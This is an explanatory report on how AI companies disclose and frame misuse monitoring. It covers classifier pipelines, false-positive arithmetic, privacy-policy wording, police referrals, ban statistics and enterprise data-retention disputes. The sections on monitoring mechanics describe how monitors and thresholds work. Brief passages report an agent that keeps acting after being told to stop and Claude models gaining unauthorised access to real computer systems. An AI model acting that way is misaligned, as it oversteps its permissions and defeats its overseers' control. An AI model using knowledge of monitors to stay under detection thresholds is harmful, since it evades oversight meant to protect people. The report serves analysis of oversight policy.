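# How disclosing and framing misuse monitoring affects user acceptance and evasion

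## What is misuse monitoring, and what can be said about it?

Misuse monitoring means looking for uses of an AI system that break the provider's rules, such as fraud, work on weapons or attacks on computer networks. It covers conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as well as the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using a browser. Software does most of the checking and people do some of it.

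A provider that monitors for misuse has to decide what to tell its users. The wording is hard to get right because the same notice goes to a nurse asking about overdoses and a person planning a poisoning. Researchers have run few experiments on AI users, and much of the evidence on the effects of such notices comes from older settings such as offices, cars, search engines and online platforms.

### From a message to a record

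When a user asks a monitored chatbot about a toxin, a model called a classifier scores how likely the exchange is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score passes a threshold the provider has set, the system flags the exchange as needing a response or a closer look. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each for one kind of harm.

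Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so a provider may screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight classifier that scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate one. In one version of the system, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. Most of those users would have noticed at most a delay. When a company says an exchange was "flagged", it may therefore mean only that the exchange was checked a second time.

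If the second check also finds a problem, the user may see a warning or a blocked reply, which OpenAI describes as typical responses in ChatGPT. The provider can also alter the answer. For example, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's message) to steer a reply away from content such as usable spam. If nobody tells the user about such a change, it is a hidden safeguard.

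According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. However, OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* states that in 2024 an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings by itself, while human agents typically reviewed violations that could lead to the loss of an account.

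A serious or repeated violation can lead to a ban, and OpenAI also closes the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Whatever action follows, Anthropic keeps a chat that its classifiers have marked as a violation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain on file for five years after the deletion of the chat that would show whether it was right.

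An agent task goes through much the same stages, with two complications. The first is that the flag can arrive in the middle of the work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that uses the model's internal states to produce a new score at every token (a word or part of one). In one simulated task, a user asked an agent to help retire a billing system. The opening request to take inventory raised no alert, but a later instruction to overwrite the ledger beyond recovery did, as did the agent's own reasoning and command. If the job had been legitimate, the flag would have interrupted it halfway through. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by whole sessions, because a single false flag can spoil a harmless session.

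A single task may also show too little to identify misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that a provider cannot connect them if it discards each interaction after scoring it. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, and many business customers found this difficult. A provider's response can also apply to a whole organisation. When Anthropic warns business customers who build on its models, it bases the warning on violations across their entire account, and OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews activity. A warning may therefore reach an administrator who never saw the request behind it.

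### What a provider can disclose, and when

Disclosure is what a provider tells people about all this, and it has five separable parts:

- **Existence:** that monitoring takes place at all.
- **Scope:** which products, accounts and kinds of content it covers, and which it leaves out.
- **Purpose:** what the provider wants to prevent, and for whose benefit.
- **Method:** whether software or people do the checking, what sets off a closer look, and how long the records last.
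- **Consequences:** what may follow, from a slower answer to a call to the police.

A provider can disclose some parts of its monitoring without disclosing others. For example, "We use automated tools to keep our community safe" discloses existence and purpose, but doesn't tell a user whether a stranger might read her messages about her divorce. Method is the riskiest part for the provider to disclose, because it ranges from facts that any user might reasonably want, such as that people may read flagged chats, to details that mainly help someone trying to stay under a threshold.

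The timing of a notice also matters, because it affects what a person can do with the information. At sign-up, she can decide whether to use the service and for what. When a request is flagged, she can drop it, reword it or object. After a penalty, the useful facts are the reason for it and how to appeal. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* covers a stage between the flag and the penalty. It tells users that a warning is not a suspension, but that further violations may lead to one. For the stage after a penalty, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" give details and reasons.

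### The same facts in three versions

Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis and stated purpose for the same facts. The three invented notices below all say that software checks every conversation, that staff may read flagged ones, that the aim is to prevent harm, that users can lose their accounts for violations, and that they can appeal.

*Neutral:* "Automated systems check every conversation for uses our policy forbids, to prevent harm. Staff may read flagged conversations. We may suspend an account that breaks the policy, and its holder can appeal."

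A notice with a protective framing might read, "We want everyone to be able to use this service safely. To prevent harm, automated systems check every conversation for uses that our policy forbids, and staff may read flagged conversations. If we suspend your account for breaking the policy, you can appeal."

A punitive notice might read, "If you break our policy, you may lose your account. Automated systems check every conversation for forbidden uses, and staff may read flagged ones. We do this to prevent harm. You can appeal a suspension."

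Real rewordings usually change a notice's content as well as its tone. For some cybersecurity requests, OpenAI has replaced a notice that began "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" with a milder one that begins "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". The older notice told users that flags had built up over several conversations. The newer one mentions only a single request and a delay, although OpenAI explains on its help page that recent account activity can also play a part. If users reacted better to the new notice, that alone would not show whether the gentler wording or the missing fact was the cause. Any study that compares a "friendly" notice with a "strict" one has the same problem unless both notices give the same facts.

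### Five outcomes that need separate counts

To ask whether a notice "works" is to run together several things that people may do after reading it.

| Outcome | What it means | What the provider's own logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A person knows of the monitoring, keeps using the service and regards the monitoring as legitimate | Steady use; the person's opinion appears only in surveys |
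| Compliance | A person keeps to the rules that the monitoring enforces | Fewer correct flags |
| Evasion | A person continues the forbidden conduct while trying to avoid detection | Fewer correct flags, if the attempt succeeds |
| Displacement | A person moves the forbidden conduct to another service, account, time or topic | Fewer correct flags in the old place |
| Chilling effect | A person gives up legitimate activity for fear of surveillance or misjudgment | Fewer conversations on sensitive subjects, and fewer false flags |

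If flags fall by a third after a provider rewrites its notice, the provider doesn't learn much, because anything in the table except the first row could explain the drop. Displacement is especially easy to mistake for success. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the groups it investigates seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Such a group can disappear from one company's logs while continuing its operation elsewhere.

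The same disclosure can improve one outcome and worsen another. The punitive notice above might deter a teenager from trying to write a phishing message, which improves compliance, but it might also deter a crime novelist from asking about arsenic, which is a chilling effect. Similarly, if a provider publishes a full account of its monitoring method, a bank's compliance officer may finally have what she needs to approve the service, which raises acceptance, but a fraudster may search the same account for ways to evade monitoring. Evidence is needed to establish how large these effects are, and a study that measures only one of them can make a notice look better or worse than it is.

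### Most flags fall on legitimate users

How much weight each outcome deserves depends on who is reading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones (false positives). About 8% of the roughly 1,090 flags would be correct.

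In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are misuse, *s* the share of misuse that the classifier catches and *f* the share of legitimate conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When misuse is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f* and *p*. A classifier that caught all 100 cases would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%. If misuse were ten times as common, the share would rise to 47% with no change to the classifier.

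The invented 0.1% is a realistic figure. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated some of their test systems to that rate on a public collection of chats. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons caused extra refusals on 0.38% of harmless queries, and the newer version on 0.05% over a month of real traffic. In the example, about 2% of flags would be correct at the first rate and about 15% at the second. Both rates cover a single family of harms, and a provider that runs several classifiers at once collects false positives from each.

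For agents, the false-positive rate depends heavily on what people use them for. Alfano and colleagues ran their classifier over 3,217 harmless coding sessions and flagged 0.09% of them at a strict threshold and 0.56% at a looser one. At the looser threshold, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless tasks in their main test set, which were harder to tell from misuse. False positives therefore probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, and OpenAI warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research. These errors could also lead to more errors. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive filters for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and a researcher whose work is repeatedly misclassified might become subject to them.

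False flags also take up reviewers' time. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, the researchers were looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury rather than misuse, but false flags create the same problem in both cases. At first, they sent a session to clinicians if at least one of four automated runs flagged it. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could review, so the researchers required three runs out of four for the next batch. A stricter threshold reduces the reviewers' work but risks missing more real cases.

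OpenAI says that in its checks for child sexual abuse material, human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. This is a common reassurance, and the rule does limit what reviewers read. But if only 8% of flags are correct, as in the example, 92% of the conversations reviewers open belong to people who did nothing wrong.

The audience for a disclosure therefore depends on when it is made. At sign-up, practically every reader is a legitimate user. In the invented case, a notice shown when a conversation is flagged reaches about eleven legitimate conversations for every one that is misuse. That is a good reason to tell users, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* does, that seeing the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Human review would then raise the proportion of misuse among the remaining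 flags. If reviewers judged 95% of the misuse and 95% of the legitimate conversations correctly, they would uphold about 86 of the correct flags and 50 of the false ones, so more than a third of the penalties would still be mistakes.

Published appeal figures cannot show how close real systems come to that. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans, and the ban total includes accounts closed for other reasons, such as use from an unsupported country.

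## What do AI companies tell chatbot users about monitoring?

The large AI companies tell users somewhere that their conversations may be reviewed. But users often have to piece together several documents to learn who may read a flagged chat, how long the company keeps it and when the police may see it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to compare closely. They spread this information across their documents differently, and OpenAI published its fullest account only after a mass shooting.

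### Where users can find the wording

OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety describes most of its monitoring process. OpenAI says automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers, blocklists and hash matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material). The statement also describes the later steps, from staff review to police referral, but not how long OpenAI keeps a flagged conversation or whether a user ever learns of a referral. It is a company announcement filed under "Safety", so someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a rash has no particular reason to read it.

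Anthropic spreads its information about monitoring over at least four documents. Its privacy policy explains why the company monitors use and when it may share data with the police. The help article *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for flagged chats. It is one of 26 articles for personal accounts listed on Anthropic's *Consumers* page. Separate pages cover government requests, and warnings and appeals.

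| | OpenAI, April 2026 statement | Anthropic, several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Automated systems look for possible violations | Privacy policy: preventing abuse is one purpose of data use, and some chats are "flagged for safety review" |
| Scope | ChatGPT, with no list of plans | Privacy policy: personal accounts; business content falls under separate contracts |
| Human review | Trained staff assess flagged activity in context | Safety pages: people review alongside classifiers |
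| Retention | No period given | Help article: up to two years for a flagged chat, seven for its scores |
| Police | OpenAI notifies them of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Privacy policy: Anthropic may share data to prevent serious harm to people or property |
| Appeal | Users can appeal enforcement decisions | Transparency and help pages: banned users can appeal |

OpenAI describes what it does about involving the police, while Anthropic describes what it may do. Anthropic's condition for disclosure also covers harm to property, and the harm need not be imminent. According to the summary of Anthropic's separate page on government requests in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the company generally hands over user information only under valid legal process, except in emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. Someone who read only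 that page would expect fewer disclosures than the privacy policy permits.

Anthropic also sets no firm limit on how long it can keep chats. It removes an ordinary Claude chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, and can normally keep a flagged chat for up to two years. But in the same article, it reserves the right to keep any chat "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy".

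In 2025, other companies' wording focused more on who might read a chat than on the consequences of misuse. Google's privacy notice for Gemini warned users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and said that reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years even if the user deleted her activity. Meta's terms for its AI products reserved the right to review conversations by machine or by hand, and Microsoft's terms for Copilot carried a similar warning. xAI, which makes Grok, promised to remove deleted conversations within 30 days unless it needed them for reasons such as safety or the law. Gemini and Copilot users had to consult Google's or Microsoft's company-wide privacy policy to find out when the authorities might receive a chat.

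"Human review" can also mean either a quality check or a misuse review. Google's reviewers read samples of chats to improve the product. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) mentions contractors who can see the prompts, photos and edits that people make with Copilot's image editor. They are asked to judge whether the output is accurate, not to flag misuse. A quality check normally has no consequences for the user, whereas a misuse review can end in a ban or a call to the police. If a company tells users only that people may review conversations, they can't tell which kind of review they are agreeing to.

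### How Anthropic summarised a new police clause

A new version of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, shows that the January version let Anthropic give personal data to "governmental regulatory authorities" as the law required or to assist in investigations. Anthropic could also give data to unnamed "third parties" if it judged this necessary to protect someone's health and safety. The July version names law enforcement and lets Anthropic share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

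Anthropic could arguably have reported a threat to the police under the old wording too, since the police are a third party. The new wording makes that much clearer to anyone who reads the policy, but most people probably read only the summary, if they read anything. In that summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic says it has "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". The summary has headings for connected apps, identity checks and research interviews, but it doesn't mention the police.

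The press didn't draw attention to the police clause either. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* says most outside commentary focused on the identity checks, and its own long account of the update doesn't mention the clause.

The summary also omits an exception about training. Anthropic says there that users can control whether their conversations help to improve its models, and in its help article on data storage it tells people who switch the setting off that it "will not use" their chats for future training. But according to the policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces, even after an opt-out Anthropic will use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or conduct safety research.

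An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already contained this exception, when the company did not otherwise train on users' chats without their permission. According to PPC Land, Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect the two to enforce its rules. If most flags are false, as in the worked example earlier, many of the chats Anthropic uses under this exception may come from people who broke no rule and had opted out.

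The summary left out the two facts that matter most to a person whose chat is flagged by mistake. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to conceal anything. It published the full text a month before it took effect, and a summary has to leave things out.

### OpenAI's disclosure of August 2025

OpenAI ran into trouble over a fact it had disclosed in an odd place. On 26 August 2025, it published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about how ChatGPT responds to people in mental or emotional distress. The same day, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

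OpenAI explained partway through a list of safeguards that when users were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers could ban accounts, and if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

Press reports focused on the passage about the police, and people reacted angrily online. Some objected to staff reading their chats at all. Critics also noted that OpenAI had cited its users' privacy in resisting a demand from the *New York Times* for ChatGPT logs.

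The episode is weak evidence about framing. OpenAI used a protective framing, presenting the whole post as being about helping people, and the reaction was still hostile. But many of those who reacted had probably learned of the practice from a headline about the police and never saw OpenAI's wording. The placement may also have done harm. A person who came to the post because she was confiding in ChatGPT about her depression would have found a passage on police referral in the middle of it, and she might easily have missed the sentence that exempted her. The angry reactions also don't show how many users objected, or whether any of them stopped using the service.

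OpenAI's privacy policy had already allowed it to share data to protect people's safety. Many people were still surprised, which suggests that they had not learned this from the policy.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the account's posts had alarmed staff enough for them to consider alerting law enforcement. TechSpot reports that by September British Columbia was suing the company, arguing that it could have prevented the shooting.

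O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria.

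The newer criteria allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. At least part of this change seems to have come before the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with mental-health and police experts to "several months" before her letter. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to go further. The letter doesn't mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the earlier, stricter criteria.

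A user could hardly have noticed this change from OpenAI's public wording, which referred to an "imminent" threat in August 2025 and an "imminent and credible" risk in 2026. Although the phrases were similar, the outcome for the same account changed from a ban to a referral. Users still can't tell from the current standard how explicit a violent message must be before OpenAI reports it to the police.

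The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but that it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then passed that account to the police. This one failure doesn't show how often banned users return. The letter doesn't describe what the attacker did with the second account, so it is unclear whether the violent conversations had moved there or had stopped.

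OpenAI published its April statement a week after news that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University. The statement opened with mass shootings and threats to officials, rather than with users in distress as the August post had, and presented monitoring as part of OpenAI's response to violence. OpenAI also made its wording on referral firmer, changing from "may" refer cases in August to "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk.

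According to the statement, OpenAI may contact parents as well as the police. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, the company may notify the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but the parent can't read the conversations. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact to receive such notices.

This describes the process much better than the August passage, but it still gives no examples of what would and would not lead to a referral. The most useful example OpenAI has published is in a letter to a Canadian minister, where it said it would now report the June 2025 account. O'Leary had also promised to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but the April statement contains no figures on how many users OpenAI reports.

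### The Florida arrest

Deputies in Florida arrested a woman at the end of September 2026 after, investigators say, Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. The details come mostly from the arrest report and local television. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she allegedly wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. The investigators stated that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that her messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which contacted law enforcement. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September, and her arraignment was set for 2 November.

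Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when these accounts appeared in early October. The sequence resembles the process Anthropic describes in its documents, but as Tech Times UK points out, a general policy doesn't establish how the company handled this particular chat. The investigators may also have been speaking loosely when they mentioned "key phrases", because Anthropic describes classifiers that score the content of an exchange rather than search for particular words.

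Sheriff Carmine Marceno told WINK News that the woman said she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, takes this to mean that she apparently didn't know employees could read her chats. That may be so, but her remark is weak evidence of what Claude users in general understand. It was reported secondhand, through the sheriff, and a person accused of making a threat has an obvious reason to describe her words as private.

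What the company had told users could also affect the charge. According to TechSpot's summary, the Florida statute covers a written threat only if the writer makes it in a way that allows another person to view it. A message to a chatbot has no human addressee, so whether it qualifies might depend partly on the possibility of staff review, and perhaps on how clearly the company had disclosed that possibility.

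Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That month, a Florida man was arrested after OpenAI told the FBI about his threats against his former girlfriend, according to an AI-generated incident summary, OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

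Many people probably first hear of monitoring through stories like these, and the companies don't control the wording. Marceno told the public that "you are never truly anonymous". This framing is much more punitive than any company has used in its own notice, and it omits the conditions under which a company would report someone.

### Bans, appeals and errors

Companies can also tell users about monitoring by publishing figures. Anthropic updates its counts of bans and appeals every six months. The January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and provides a baseline for the newer figures.

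| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but the number of overturned bans grew about twenty-five-fold, so overturned bans roughly tripled relative to both. Anthropic's decisions may have become less accurate, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals mix misuse with other violations, so the rise could also reflect more bans under a rule that is easy to misapply. Some of the appeals decided in early 2026 may also have concerned bans from 2025.

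Even for a single half-year, the error rate is unknown because 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If every appeal decision was right and none of the users who didn't appeal were banned by mistake, Anthropic made 42,000 mistaken bans in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of its bans. If the users who didn't appeal were instead banned by mistake as often as those who did, the total was about 1.2 million. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which favours the lower estimate. But some wrongly banned users won't bother, especially if they can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and reviewers may uphold bans they should have reversed.

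The 11.4 million bans in six months come to about 63,000 a day, which raises the question of how many involve human review. In the policy text on ConductAtlas, Anthropic states that it makes no decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person "based solely on automated processing". Either people take some part in a very large number of bans, or Anthropic doesn't count the loss of an account as a significant effect. The difference matters to a banned user because it determines whether an appeal is the first time a person looks at her case.

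Appeals can reveal only accounts that were wrongly closed, because nobody appeals a decision to leave an account open. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit over an alleged failure to keep a dangerous user out. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She accuses the company of failing to suspend the man's access or warn the people named in his chats. If her allegations are true, human review made the outcome worse.

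Anthropic's page also gives no total for referrals to the police, although it lists 15,079 alerts to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes a finding by Tom's Hardware that Anthropic's report on government requests lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025. That report counts requests from the authorities and leaves out cases that Anthropic refers on its own initiative, so a Claude user can't conclude from the zero that Anthropic made no referrals to the police.

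## How did business customers respond to monitoring of their AI agents?

Businesses objected much more to AI companies keeping their data than to being monitored. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping 30 days of prompts and responses even from customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep them after processing. By September Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that would look for misuse across sessions while leaving the records with the customer.

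### Why agents need monitoring across sessions

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example of misuse spread over several conversations from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could be routine for a system administrator, but together they may point to an attack. A monitor can connect them only if it has kept some record of the first.

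*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also wants records to spot thieves using a customer's own login. Because their requests come from a valid account, the main clue may be unusual account activity.

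The same records can reveal an agent misbehaving when its user has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To catch such failures, a monitor has to compare what the agent is doing now with what the user allowed earlier, perhaps in another session.

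A provider can therefore truthfully tell a customer that the same monitoring checks for abuse by users or for faults in the provider's own product. The first explanation makes the customer's staff possible suspects, while the second presents the monitoring as protection for the customer. Anthropic gave only the first explanation for its new retention rule.

### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which the company has since updated, applies the rule to these models and later ones of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule changed the terms only for organisations with zero data retention, and they could keep zero retention by staying with older models.

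Even under its earlier "zero" retention agreements, Anthropic kept the results from its safety classifiers and could store content where it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, so these customers were already subject to monitoring. Under the June change, Anthropic would store everything for 30 days, flagged or not, and its staff might read some of it.

Anthropic said it needed the records to detect attacks such as espionage and extortion campaigns. It promised that its staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Business customers could find most of this on one page, while Claude users with personal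 accounts had to consult several.

Even so, the rule reportedly led Microsoft to restrict its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 within a day. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* cited unnamed sources who said that the model was missing from the menu in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Reuters reported the same day that Microsoft's legal teams were evaluating the new requirements, but it attributed everything to The Verge. Both reports therefore rest on The Verge's sources, without public confirmation from Microsoft. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* described the restriction as temporary.

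According to The Verge's sources, Microsoft's staff could still use every other Claude model because those models operated with zero data retention. Anthropic's safety classifiers covered those models too, so if the sources were right, Microsoft can't have been objecting to automated monitoring in general. Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its own customers through its Foundry platform and GitHub Copilot, which suggests that it was concerned about confidentiality rather than a defect in the model. Offering the model while restricting its own staff isn't necessarily inconsistent, since each customer could decide what to do with its own data.

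Some regulated businesses may have had little choice but to refuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* claims that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is probably too strong, since the GDPR doesn't generally forbid a supplier to store data for a month. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls such storage "awkward to sign off", which seems closer to the truth. Anthropic later acknowledged that a business may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts when it lets another company hold its data, so a law firm could have been unable to agree even if it trusted Anthropic completely.

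In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers "who have come to expect zero retention" would react poorly to the rule. It also thought the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt a similar rule.

### Two systems that leave the records with the customer

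OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. In both systems, software looks for patterns across a customer's sessions without the provider's staff reading the conversations. The last column of the table below assumes the customer has chosen all of Anthropic's optional controls.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
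|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | The customer; OpenAI was also developing storage of its own | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer can hold its own, and must for data stored by OpenAI | The customer |
| Who sees a flag | Anthropic | The customer sees the full alert, OpenAI its category and severity | The customer |
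| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Position by December 2026 | Still the default for Anthropic's most capable models | Phased rollout since September | Public beta since November |

OpenAI's promise has an exception for apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report this material, so the company keeps flagged images and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention.

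According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI's system encrypts an interaction when a classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it. The system then writes the record to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for at least 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. The customer has therefore agreed to store some of its conversations for as long as Anthropic had wanted to, but its own security team controls access to them.

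Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to provide staff to review alerts. These reviewers may well clear false positives faster than Anthropic's could, because they can find out that an apparent break-in was a security test their own department had ordered. But they are badly placed to stop misuse their employer has approved, such as fraud, because the alerts would go to the company committing it.

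In such a case, OpenAI still learns the type and severity of an alert and can use these to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go "directly to the customer" and doesn't mention a similar signal for Anthropic's own staff. A customer can contest OpenAI's decision by offering the underlying conversations as evidence, but a law firm might then have to breach its clients' confidentiality to keep its account.

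Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's central promise to detect misuse without retaining business customers' data. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers the design entirely feasible but difficult to verify. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. Convective reports that the rollout began on 22 September. Its account draws on OpenAI's announcement and implementation guide and doesn't mention a white paper.

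Anthropic's system reached public beta later, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses. Pogorelec reports that customers could use the system directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft's. The cloud provider runs the safeguards for Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, so a notice there that said only "Anthropic monitors your use" would be misleading.

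The June rule was still in force then, despite CX Today's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum retention period and applies it to Fable 5.2, added on 9 November. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications until the new system is ready for them, but Anthropic can withdraw this exception. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

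### Did the wording change minds, or the control?

In September, Anthropic made the same main argument for keeping records as it had in June, but it now put privacy first and gave customers more reasons to want the monitoring for themselves. It mentioned stolen credentials and agents that act destructively on their own, and said that businesses wanted help monitoring agents. CX Today quotes a promise of "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" from the announcement of Fable 5.1.

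"Complete" is an overstatement because, as The Stack explains, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Gaining control over who else sees that data is a real improvement for customers, but another company's software still reads their conversations.

OpenAI's wording is an even clearer case of framing. Its earlier safeguards for these customers had checked each interaction separately, so Private Safety Processing increased monitoring. Yet OpenAI announced it under the title "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models" and presented it as a way to keep an existing promise. The Next Web repeated this theme in its headline. The added monitoring could look like a concession to privacy because it followed Anthropic's rule.

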